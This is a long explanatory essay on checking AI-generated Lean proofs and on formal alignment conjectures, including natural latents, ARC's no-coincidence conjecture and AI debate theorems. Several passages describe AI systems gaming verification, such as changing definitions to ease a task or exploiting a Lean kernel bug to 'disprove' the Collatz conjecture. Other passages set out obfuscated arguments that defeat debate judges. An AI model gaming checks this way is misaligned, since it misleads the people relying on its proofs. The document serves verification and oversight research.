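When a formal statement claims too much, the mistake is easier to notice than when it claims too little, because the prover fails instead of succeeding. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers with n at least 3. This statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

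### Four tests for a Lean proof

Buzzard wrote his post on 12 November 2026 for readers who believed that any paper with Lean code must be correct, and for others who thought that bugs in Lean and cheating by AI systems made the code nearly worthless. He proposed four questions to ask about a proof, especially an AI-generated one: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Eight days later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their checklist.

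The Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was easy to check because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Other famous statements are much harder to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central question in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts.

The problem grows when AI systems translate a whole theory, with all its definitions, instead of a single statement. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most unusual groups on the list. He thought the best evidence for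 the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is decent evidence for a complete list, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one missing and make the theorem false. A successful proof doesn't provide such evidence when a wrong definition makes the claim easier to prove, as with the claim about odd coefficients.

The second test, compilation, can be hard because some of these proofs are enormous. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code first, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the library and all got the same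 exported proof file.

The third test is needed because code in a large library may not prove the statement it appears to prove. For example, a file can redefine a familiar symbol before using it. For the Riemann proof, Lean users wrote a separate file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

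### What Comparator can and cannot do

According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the user supplies a challenge file with a statement and usually a `sorry`, and someone else supplies a solution file. Comparator then:

1. builds both files in a sandbox, which stops malicious code from reaching the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data;
2. checks that everything used in the challenge's statement, including the definitions, is identical in the solution;
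3. checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted;
4. runs the proof through Lean's kernel again.

Comparator catches an AI system that changes a definition in the solution file to make its task easier. But if the challenge file already contains a mistake, like the two swapped letters in the quantilizer example, Comparator accepts a proof about the wrong agent.

Comparator is also weaker when the challenge leaves a definition open for the solver to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to some claim A, which the solver must define. The user hopes the solver will define A as "true" or "false", but the solver can define A as the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator accepts this, so according to its documentation, a person or another verifier must always inspect such answers.

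### When the kernel is wrong

The fourth test concerns the kernel, which everything else relies on. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1 always leads to 1. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, so the conjecture remained open.

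skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. When the kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it built a simplified copy of them. Some parts disappeared from the copy, so the kernel never checked them, and a nonsensical expression could be hidden there. Lean's normal interface would have caught the expression, but a program could send it straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

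Comparator would not have helped, because it relies on the same kernel. The Lean release notes confirm that an attacker could exploit the bug even when a user ran Comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug, but a week-old version of nanoda accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Using several checkers still makes cheating harder, since this proof had to exploit two separate bugs, but users need to keep all the checkers up to date.

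The Riemann proof went through unusually many checkers, written in several programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to accept the proof, and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

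Most AI-generated proofs receive much less attention. About 45 per cent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, according to Xena, and a month later nobody had systematically run the four tests on them. Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems he counted as having Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, though Buzzard still considers that corollary impressive. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

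### How often statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures* provides the best figures on misformalization. The collection has since grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations along the way:

| What went wrong | Example | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed the claim | A condition in the original is missing | 140 |
| The translator misunderstood Lean's objects or operations | For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | 103 |
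| The source left a convention unstated | The problem concerns only large numbers | 23 |
| The claim changed as people repeated it | A typo in a later paper | 15 |
| The translator misunderstood Lean's notation | A bracket is in the wrong place | 9 |
| The source contained a mathematical error | The problem as written is not the one intended | 1 |

In 252 of the 291 cases, or 87 per cent, the original wording was clear but the translator mistranslated it. Alignment questions would probably have a larger share of errors from vague wording, because their sources are less precise than a list of mathematics problems.

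These are only the mistakes that people found, so they don't give an error rate. A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements from the collection, which found 14 that did not match their source, though the true number may be higher. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for solving an easier problem. These errors got through even though reviewers with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution.

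AI provers found many of the mistakes. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations rather than new mathematics. Formalizing a problem can also improve its informal statement. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes certain kinds of values infinitely often. After several attempts to formalize it, people added conditions to the informal wording that nobody had written down before.

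The collection's formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than intended because it included an extra hypothesis by mistake. Boris Alexeev gave this version to Aristotle, an AI prover, which proved it without using the hypothesis. The proof therefore also works for the statement without the hypothesis, which is easy to check in Lean by deleting the hypothesis and recompiling the proof. If Aristotle had used the hypothesis, the kernel would still have accepted the proof, but the intended question would have remained open.

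### "Alignment" in a Lean proof

Alpöge could rely on a definition that experts had already vetted. Most alignment concepts have no such definition, and much can go wrong in writing one, as *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) shows. The paper formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean and then uses it to define AI systems with "aligned" preferences.

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. If someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li presents the Lean version as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment.

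A mistake in one of Li's axioms, continuity, changes the whole theorem. Suppose lottery *p* is at least as good as *q*, *q* is at least as good as *r*, and *p* is strictly better than *r*. Li's axiom then requires some mixture of *p* and *r*, with a nonzero chance of each, to be strictly better than *q*.

Now let *p* and *q* both be a car for certain, and let *r* be nothing. All the conditions hold, because the car is at least as good as itself. The axiom therefore requires some gamble between the car and nothing to be strictly better than the car for certain. Another of Li's axioms, independence, rules this out. If the car is better than nothing, independence requires it to stay better when one mixes both with the same third lottery. When that third lottery is also the car, the car for certain is better than every gamble between the car and nothing.

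Nobody who prefers the car to nothing can satisfy both axioms, and the same argument applies to any two lotteries. So only agents that are indifferent between everything satisfy all of Li's axioms. For them the theorem is trivially true, since every outcome can have a utility of 0. The usual version of the axiom avoids this problem by requiring *p* to be strictly better than *q*, and *q* strictly better than *r*. Li's worked example also has strict preferences, so the problem doesn't show up there.

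Li's definition of an aligned AI includes the same axioms, so every AI that meets it is indifferent between a catastrophe and a good outcome. Correcting the continuity axiom would not be enough to save the definition, because its two main alignment conditions have problems of their own. In shortened form, they are:

```lean
safetyConstraint : ∀ p x,
  isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
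deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q,
  (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

Here `pref p q` means that the AI considers *p* at least as good as *q*. The first condition requires that if *p* could lead to a catastrophe, the AI considers some lottery *q* at least as good as *p*. Because *q* can be *p* itself, every AI satisfies this condition, including one that wants a catastrophe above all else. The condition contains no bound, although Li describes it as establishing upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes.

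The second condition is meant to make the AI respect clear human preferences. If `humanPrefs` works in the same direction as `pref`, the condition is backwards. Let *p* be a catastrophe and *q* be safety. Anything that people consider no better than the catastrophe, they also consider no better than safety, so the condition requires the AI to rate the catastrophe at least as highly as safety. With the continuity axiom corrected, an AI that preferred catastrophe to safety would count as aligned, and one that preferred safety would not. The condition makes sense if `humanPrefs` works in the opposite direction, but the definition doesn't specify the direction.

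Li also claims that an AI's reward model, a learned estimate of what people want, will satisfy the theorem's axioms under certain conditions. The code declares this claim as an `axiom` instead of proving it. One of the conditions is that the data cover enough human preferences, but the code requires only that there be at least one comparison.

So Li's alignment definitions establish very little about aligned AI. Lean accepts them as well-formed code and would accept valid proofs about them. Finding these problems takes no special knowledge of AI, but someone has to read the definitions closely and try them on examples.

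### Catching mistakes before the proof

Testing simple cases with known answers would have exposed all of these problems. For example, a prover could refute a sanity lemma stating that at least one agent satisfying Li's axioms prefers a car to nothing. Another lemma could state that no aligned AI prefers guaranteed catastrophe to guaranteed safety. Li reports checking that ordinary expected-utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code in the main text checks only independence. The same check for continuity would have failed. Such tests are common in *Formal Conjectures*, where 2,144 statements are sanity checks and another 608 state basic properties of new definitions. Together these make up 36 per cent of the collection.

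A prover can also test a definition before anyone tries to prove the theorem that uses it. It could search for a contradiction in the theorem's assumptions, or for a proof that only trivial objects satisfy them. This takes little compute compared with proving a hard conjecture, and a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

Two people could also formalize a definition separately and ask a prover to show that their versions are equivalent. Li does something like this for independence, proving that the Lean version matches the classical axiom. A similar attempt for continuity would have failed, since ordinary expected-utility preferences satisfy the classical axiom but not Li's. Agreement is weaker evidence if both people copied the same source or asked the same AI model, because both versions may contain the same mistake.

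The mathematician on Manifund, who had seen Claude Code change definitions, wants people to write the statements themselves. But the plan would let AI systems fill in some definitions if the surrounding lemmas sufficiently constrained their meaning. Comparator can't check these open definitions on its own, so someone would still need to read them.

Human review is practical only if there isn't too much to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds the parts of a project that can affect what a chosen theorem means and leaves out everything used only in its proof. In one project, this reduced the material for a major theorem from 1,963 items to 5. The average reduction was between 94 and 99 per cent in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but only 27 per cent in a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions. These figures count items, not hours of work,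 and are based on the assumption that Mathlib itself is correct.

Alignment projects would probably look more like the cryptography project, at least at first. The quantilizer's definition in Lean is longer than its three-line proof. A tool that spares people from reading proofs saves little time there, and someone still has to decide whether the definition describes the agent they had in mind.

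## What does a precisely stated alignment conjecture look like?

Some alignment theorists have written conjectures that withstand close reading much better than Li's definitions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, conjectures that every extremely surprising fact of a certain kind about a circuit has a short explanation. John Wentworth and David Lorell have conjectures about when one mind's concepts translate into another's. AI systems helped prove one of their conjectures in 2026, but no prover is likely to prove ARC's.

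### From neural networks to circuits

A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights does. ARC wants to explain this in terms of the network's internal structure and use the explanation for safety tasks, such as estimating the probability of rare, harmful behaviour. A program would use the explanation, so people would not have to understand it, but the plan works only if such explanations exist.

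The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that they do because of an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this idea into a statement about reversible circuits. A circuit passes 0s and 1s along wires through simple logic gates. In a reversible circuit, different inputs always give different outputs.

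Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n wires. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a program V, the verifier, which reads C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept with any π.

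"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its cube.

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires. If the last ten inputs are zeros, the other 20 can take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. In a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 outputs should. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none does is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, which is about e^−1024, or roughly 1 in 10^445.

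Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice string could contain this explanation.

Unlikely events happen by chance if there are enough opportunities. Hilton, also of ARC, suggests comparing the probability of a coincidence with the number of bits needed to specify it. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so an event with a 1 per cent chance should occur in about ten of them.

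The same comparison shows why n has to be large. ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, with 40,320 choices for each gate. At n = 10 there are more than 10^4,600 such circuits, so we should expect many of them to have property P by luck. At n = 20 the chance that a random circuit has P falls to about 1 in 10^455,000, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The conjecture can still hold for small n because V can check every input itself.

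### Why the conjecture has these clauses

ARC first tried the property of always outputting 1, for ordinary circuits with a single output. This version failed because many random circuits give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising. V could also test a few inputs and accept if they all gave 1, without any advice.

The next version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property was that a circuit never outputs all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer worked, since an all-zero output might appear only once in 2ⁿ tries. But these random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to fix this, because computer scientists conjecture that sufficiently deep random ones are practically indistinguishable from random shuffles.

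The polynomial limits prevent V from checking every input when n is large. At n = 100 there are about 10^60 inputs that end in 100 zeros.

Without the 99% clause, V could accept everything. Even with the clause, V can wrongly accept some circuits, and it has to be able to. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten of its 30 wires alone and scrambles the other 20. Only ten of the scrambled inputs can vary, so there are 1,024 cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that ends in ten zeros. About 37 per cent of such circuits never produce that output, so they have property P by luck. ARC expects V to accept them because the first ten wires are left alone, but V would then also accept the other 63 per cent, which leave those wires alone too but lack the property. V therefore accepts plausible arguments, whereas Lean's kernel is supposed to accept only valid proofs.

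If V could never accept a circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

### What an answer would teach

ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the ZFC axioms. In that case no prover, however capable, could derive it from those axioms. The difficulty is that nobody can rule out a circuit that has property P by chance.

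Refuting the conjecture would also be extremely hard. If fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have property P, then NP = coNP would imply that the conjecture is true. Under that assumption, a refutation would prove that NP and coNP are different, which would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Neyman notes that a refutation could show that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one.

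A more realistic task for AI systems is to look for a particular V that seems to work. ARC thinks people could find one even if nobody could ever prove it meets both conditions.

A refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction. But ARC would first have to check that the conjecture hadn't failed because of a badly chosen detail. ARC considers it more likely that the conjecture is true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever verifier that relies on sampling.

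The conjecture leaves out much of the original worry. It is about circuits with property P rather than trained networks, and nobody has shown that it implies anything about trained networks. One reader urged ARC to prove such a link, and sketched a version of the conjecture about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. ARC also admits that the advice string might not describe the circuit's structure at all. Even a proof might not give ARC a usable method, because it would show only that the advice exists, and finding the advice could take longer than checking every input.

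In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing the conjecture's circuits with very wide neural networks that have random weights. They prove that the networks' outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which transforms each neuron's signal, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it averages about 0.4 and meets the condition only with that amount subtracted.

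The conjecture's exact strength may also matter less than it seems. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. ARC has since begun work on a related conjecture, described in *Low probability estimation*, about estimating what networks do.

### When do two minds share a concept?

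Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worry that an AI system could make the same predictions as people while using completely different concepts. People would then find it hard to tell the system what they care about. *Natural Latents* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a variable that the agent infers but does not observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

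For example, suppose a factory dyes each pair of socks red or blue and then prints a random pattern on each sock separately. X₁ is the left sock and X₂ is the right one. The colour satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent, neither observation gives any more information about the other. Two socks of a known colour have unrelated patterns.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine the latent. Each sock shows the colour of the pair.

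A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent also included the left sock's pattern, it would still mediate, but nobody could work it out from the right sock.

Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, but it need not satisfy redundancy. The theorem is that Alice's guarantee holds exactly when her latent is natural. For example, if Bob thinks in terms of six dye batches, three red and three blue, the batch must determine the colour, because a latent that accounts for everything the socks share must contain anything that both socks reveal.

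The other direction has a short proof. Bob could use either sock as his latent, since once he knows one sock, seeing it again adds nothing to what he knows about the other. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, so each sock alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If one latent mediates with error ε_med and another is redundant with error ε_red, then knowing the first leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the second.

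In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. From one batch, you can nearly always tell whether heads or tails will be more common in the other. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits and comes mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

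Agreement on observations is a large assumption for alignment, since a highly capable AI system would presumably predict many things better than people do. Approximate agreement isn't enough. Wentworth and Lorell found a case in which two agents make similar predictions, by the theory's own measure, but one agent's natural latent is empty and the other's contains a million bits. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept like harm or consent has a translation.

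### A $500 question and a false proof

The bias of Carol's coin is almost a natural latent. Either batch gives a similar estimate of it, but not its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic", and call a latent "deterministic" if each observation nearly determines it. In the table, Λ is the latent, I(A;B|C) is the number of bits that B gives about A when C is known, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty left in A when B is known.

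| Error | Stochastic latent | Deterministic latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) |
| Redundancy, from X₁ | I(Λ;X₂\|X₁) | H(Λ\|X₁) |
| Redundancy, from X₂ | I(Λ;X₁\|X₂) | H(Λ\|X₂) |

Stochastic latents are more general than deterministic ones but harder to work with. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that, for some constant C, whenever a stochastic latent exists with some error, a deterministic one exists with an error at most C times as large. They hoped C would be about 2 or 3.

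In May they offered another $500 for a proof that any two observations have a "maximal" redundant variable, which contains approximately all the information in any other redundant variable. A reader sketched a counterexample without working out every detail, and nobody seems to have settled the question.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell closed the April bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with C = 9. They expected it to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. The proof depended on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which they had published the day before.

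Two other researchers, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, went through the proof to understand it and improve the value of C. They found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they showed that the error in one step could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations but had attributed them to numerical error.

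Lorell (2025) acknowledged the mistake and proved a version of the failed step that measured errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This didn't answer the original question. The theorem about Alice and Bob still stood because it concerns deterministic latents, but Wentworth and Lorell no longer had a proof that such latents were general enough.

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture and failed. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one, so they still believed the conjecture. They suggested that an automated prover might solve it within a year or two.

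### The proof from Lean

The proof came after seven months. Lorell spent about a month using frontier language models to formalize and prove the conjecture in Lean, and announced the result in August 2026. The proof gives C = 1771. He published no version in ordinary mathematical language because the argument was too ugly to present, so mathematicians have learned little from it about why the conjecture is true.

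One reader worried that the AI systems had proved something other than the intended statement. Another researcher had already formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof worked for this handwritten version too, and the result passed Comparator. One commenter had asked two AI models to check the proof for exploits, but the Comparator check against the handwritten version is much better evidence than the models' answers.

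Insisting on Lean probably mattered. Another researcher had spent about two weeks on the same problem with Claude Fable, which produced a purported proof. He asked for a formal version, but gave up after a week of the model finding and fixing flaws.

A constant of C = 1771 makes the theorem weak. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are yes-or-no observations and a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 17.71 bits. But a latent that always has the same value has no redundancy error and at most 1 bit of mediation error, so the bound is useless here. Claude Fable helped reduce C to 698, and further work reduced it to 96, which gives a bound of 0.96 bits in this example. According to a later contribution, the best possible C is at least 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's searches had missed the worst cases.

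AI systems also helped with variations on the problem. One researcher hoped for a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent had to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors could grow, by at most a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 refuted it with a counterexample in which X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank, so its redundancy error is tiny. A deterministic latent can't reveal X₁ only occasionally, and one that mediates as well as the stochastic latent has 1,000 times as much redundancy error. This factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X₁ less often. The researcher agreed that the stronger result was false.

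Someone else who knew the subject well used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, and said he was happy with the formal statements after reading them. He then noticed that they were weaker than he intended, because they covered only latents recoverable from all the observations except one. He had meant latents recoverable from any single observation, and later added proofs for those too.

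AI systems seem to have helped settle few other open alignment conjectures in 2025 or 2026. Lorell's theorem is the clearest case. It is purely a result in information theory, and neither its statement nor its proof mentions AI. Everyone had agreed on the exact question for more than a year before the proof. One researcher who worked on the follow-up results called the problem a fun challenge but didn't think it was particularly important for the wider research programme.

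## How did the theorems about AI debate change as their flaws were found?

Researchers proved a theorem about AI debate in 2018 and have since replaced its statement several times, mostly because an assumption turned out to be unrealistic. By contrast, the conjecture about natural latents kept the same wording for more than a year while people looked for a proof.

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to win such debates. They hoped this would make the systems honest, because they expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie.

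In one example of a debate, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last disputed point, rather than weigh every argument about every destination.

### The 2018 theorem

To state this precisely, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. They proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer, provided both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

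The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook theorem. Any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns and a quick check decides who won. The answer is yes exactly when Alice can force a win.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, of which 97 are below 512. The 97 is correct, so her count for the upper half must be wrong, and Bob challenges it. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. To settle a count of all primes of up to 200 digits, 665 halvings are enough, although no computer could test that many numbers one by one.

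But Bob has to know the correct count for each half, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as only analogies and did not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several flaws by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use a vague word and decide later what it had meant. For AI debaters, the solution was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

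The researchers had no solution for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can find, even when both know that the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build one. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. She then splits each assertion the same way, using new claims that nobody can settle. After ten rounds her argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and even she doesn't know which.

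Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and each debate ends with the judge checking a random step. On average, the judge finds the error in one debate out of 1,000. The judge has about a 90 per cent chance of not finding it in 100 debates, and needs about 3,000 debates for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Rejecting all arguments of this kind would not help, because an honest argument with 1,000 correct steps looks almost the same, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that the honest one contains an error somewhere.

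The 2018 theorem is still true, because with unlimited computing power Bob could settle A and all the other claims and go straight to the false step. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify, which are roughly those with arguments short enough to write out in full.

The proof of the 2018 theorem had no mistake, so an AI prover could have proved the theorem without revealing that perfect play might take too much computation. Other researchers had pointed out this problem before Barnes and Christiano's experiments showed how easily a dishonest person could exploit it in practice.

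### A limit on the honest debater's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) put the limit on computation into the theorem. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge can consult human judgement only a few times.

In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because each step is small enough for Bob to check and he can check all 1,000. If an AI system drafted a long contract, a person would need to read only a few sentences of it. But the method covers only work that people could have checked in full, given enough time, whereas the 2018 theorem also covered arguments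 far too long for anyone to write down.

People often disagree, so the main theorem treats human answers as random. Suppose an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because its methods are flawed. Alice must estimate the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if the share who agree is too far from 3/4.

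Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that the task is "K-Lipschitz". This roughly means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ. The number of human answers the judge needs then depends on K², not on the length of the task.

For a fixed K, this number is constant but large. With K = 1, the constants printed in the paper imply that settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers. Better constants may be possible, but the procedure is impractical with the theorem as printed.

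### What the Lean version checked

This is the theorem that Irving formalized in Lean. According to the documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code covers the correctness of the protocol. The Lean version differs from the paper in several ways:

| | Paper | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | The two debaters generate it together | A trusted outside source |
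| Cost | Running time and questions to human judgement | Only questions to human judgement |
| The K-Lipschitz condition | Must hold for every input | Must hold for the input under debate |
| Constants | As printed | Different |

The Lean theorem's K-Lipschitz condition assumes less than the printed one, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. According to the paper, readers who are unsure about the constants should trust the Lean ones. But the Lean theorem also assumes an outside source of randomness, which the printed theorem does not, and the limits on running time have not been formalized. The theorem that Lean's kernel checked is therefore close to the printed one but not identical.

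It also can't test whether real people's answers behave like the random answers in the model. Irving called the paper "just a baby step" when he announced the formalization.

### Probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim, and in the last round the judge compares Bob's estimate with human judgement.

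Suppose Alice builds her 1,000-step argument by splitting a claim into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. If neither debater can find the false part, Bob can give each of the first ten parts a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true part, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. In the next two rounds his error shrinks to about 0.01 and then 0.001. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from obfuscation even if Bob never finds the flaw.

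However, a dishonest Bob can now attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part. To protect an honest Alice, the theorem assumes that her argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such z′:

P(z′ leads to a different conclusion from z) ≤ ρ · ε

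Every split that Alice's strategy might reach has to meet this condition.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 40ε. The chance of ten or more is therefore at most 40ε/10 = 4ε, which makes the split 4-stable.

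Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. If the errors never occur together, the chance that one of the ten is wrong is 10ε, so ρ is 10. With naive recursion, three rounds with ten subclaims each would take about 10³ = 1,000 debates before one exposes the flaw. In the new protocol, the number grows in proportion to ρ³, which is 64 for ρ = 4 but still 1,000 for ρ = 10.

Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so this kind of debate works poorly for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the less exact ones.

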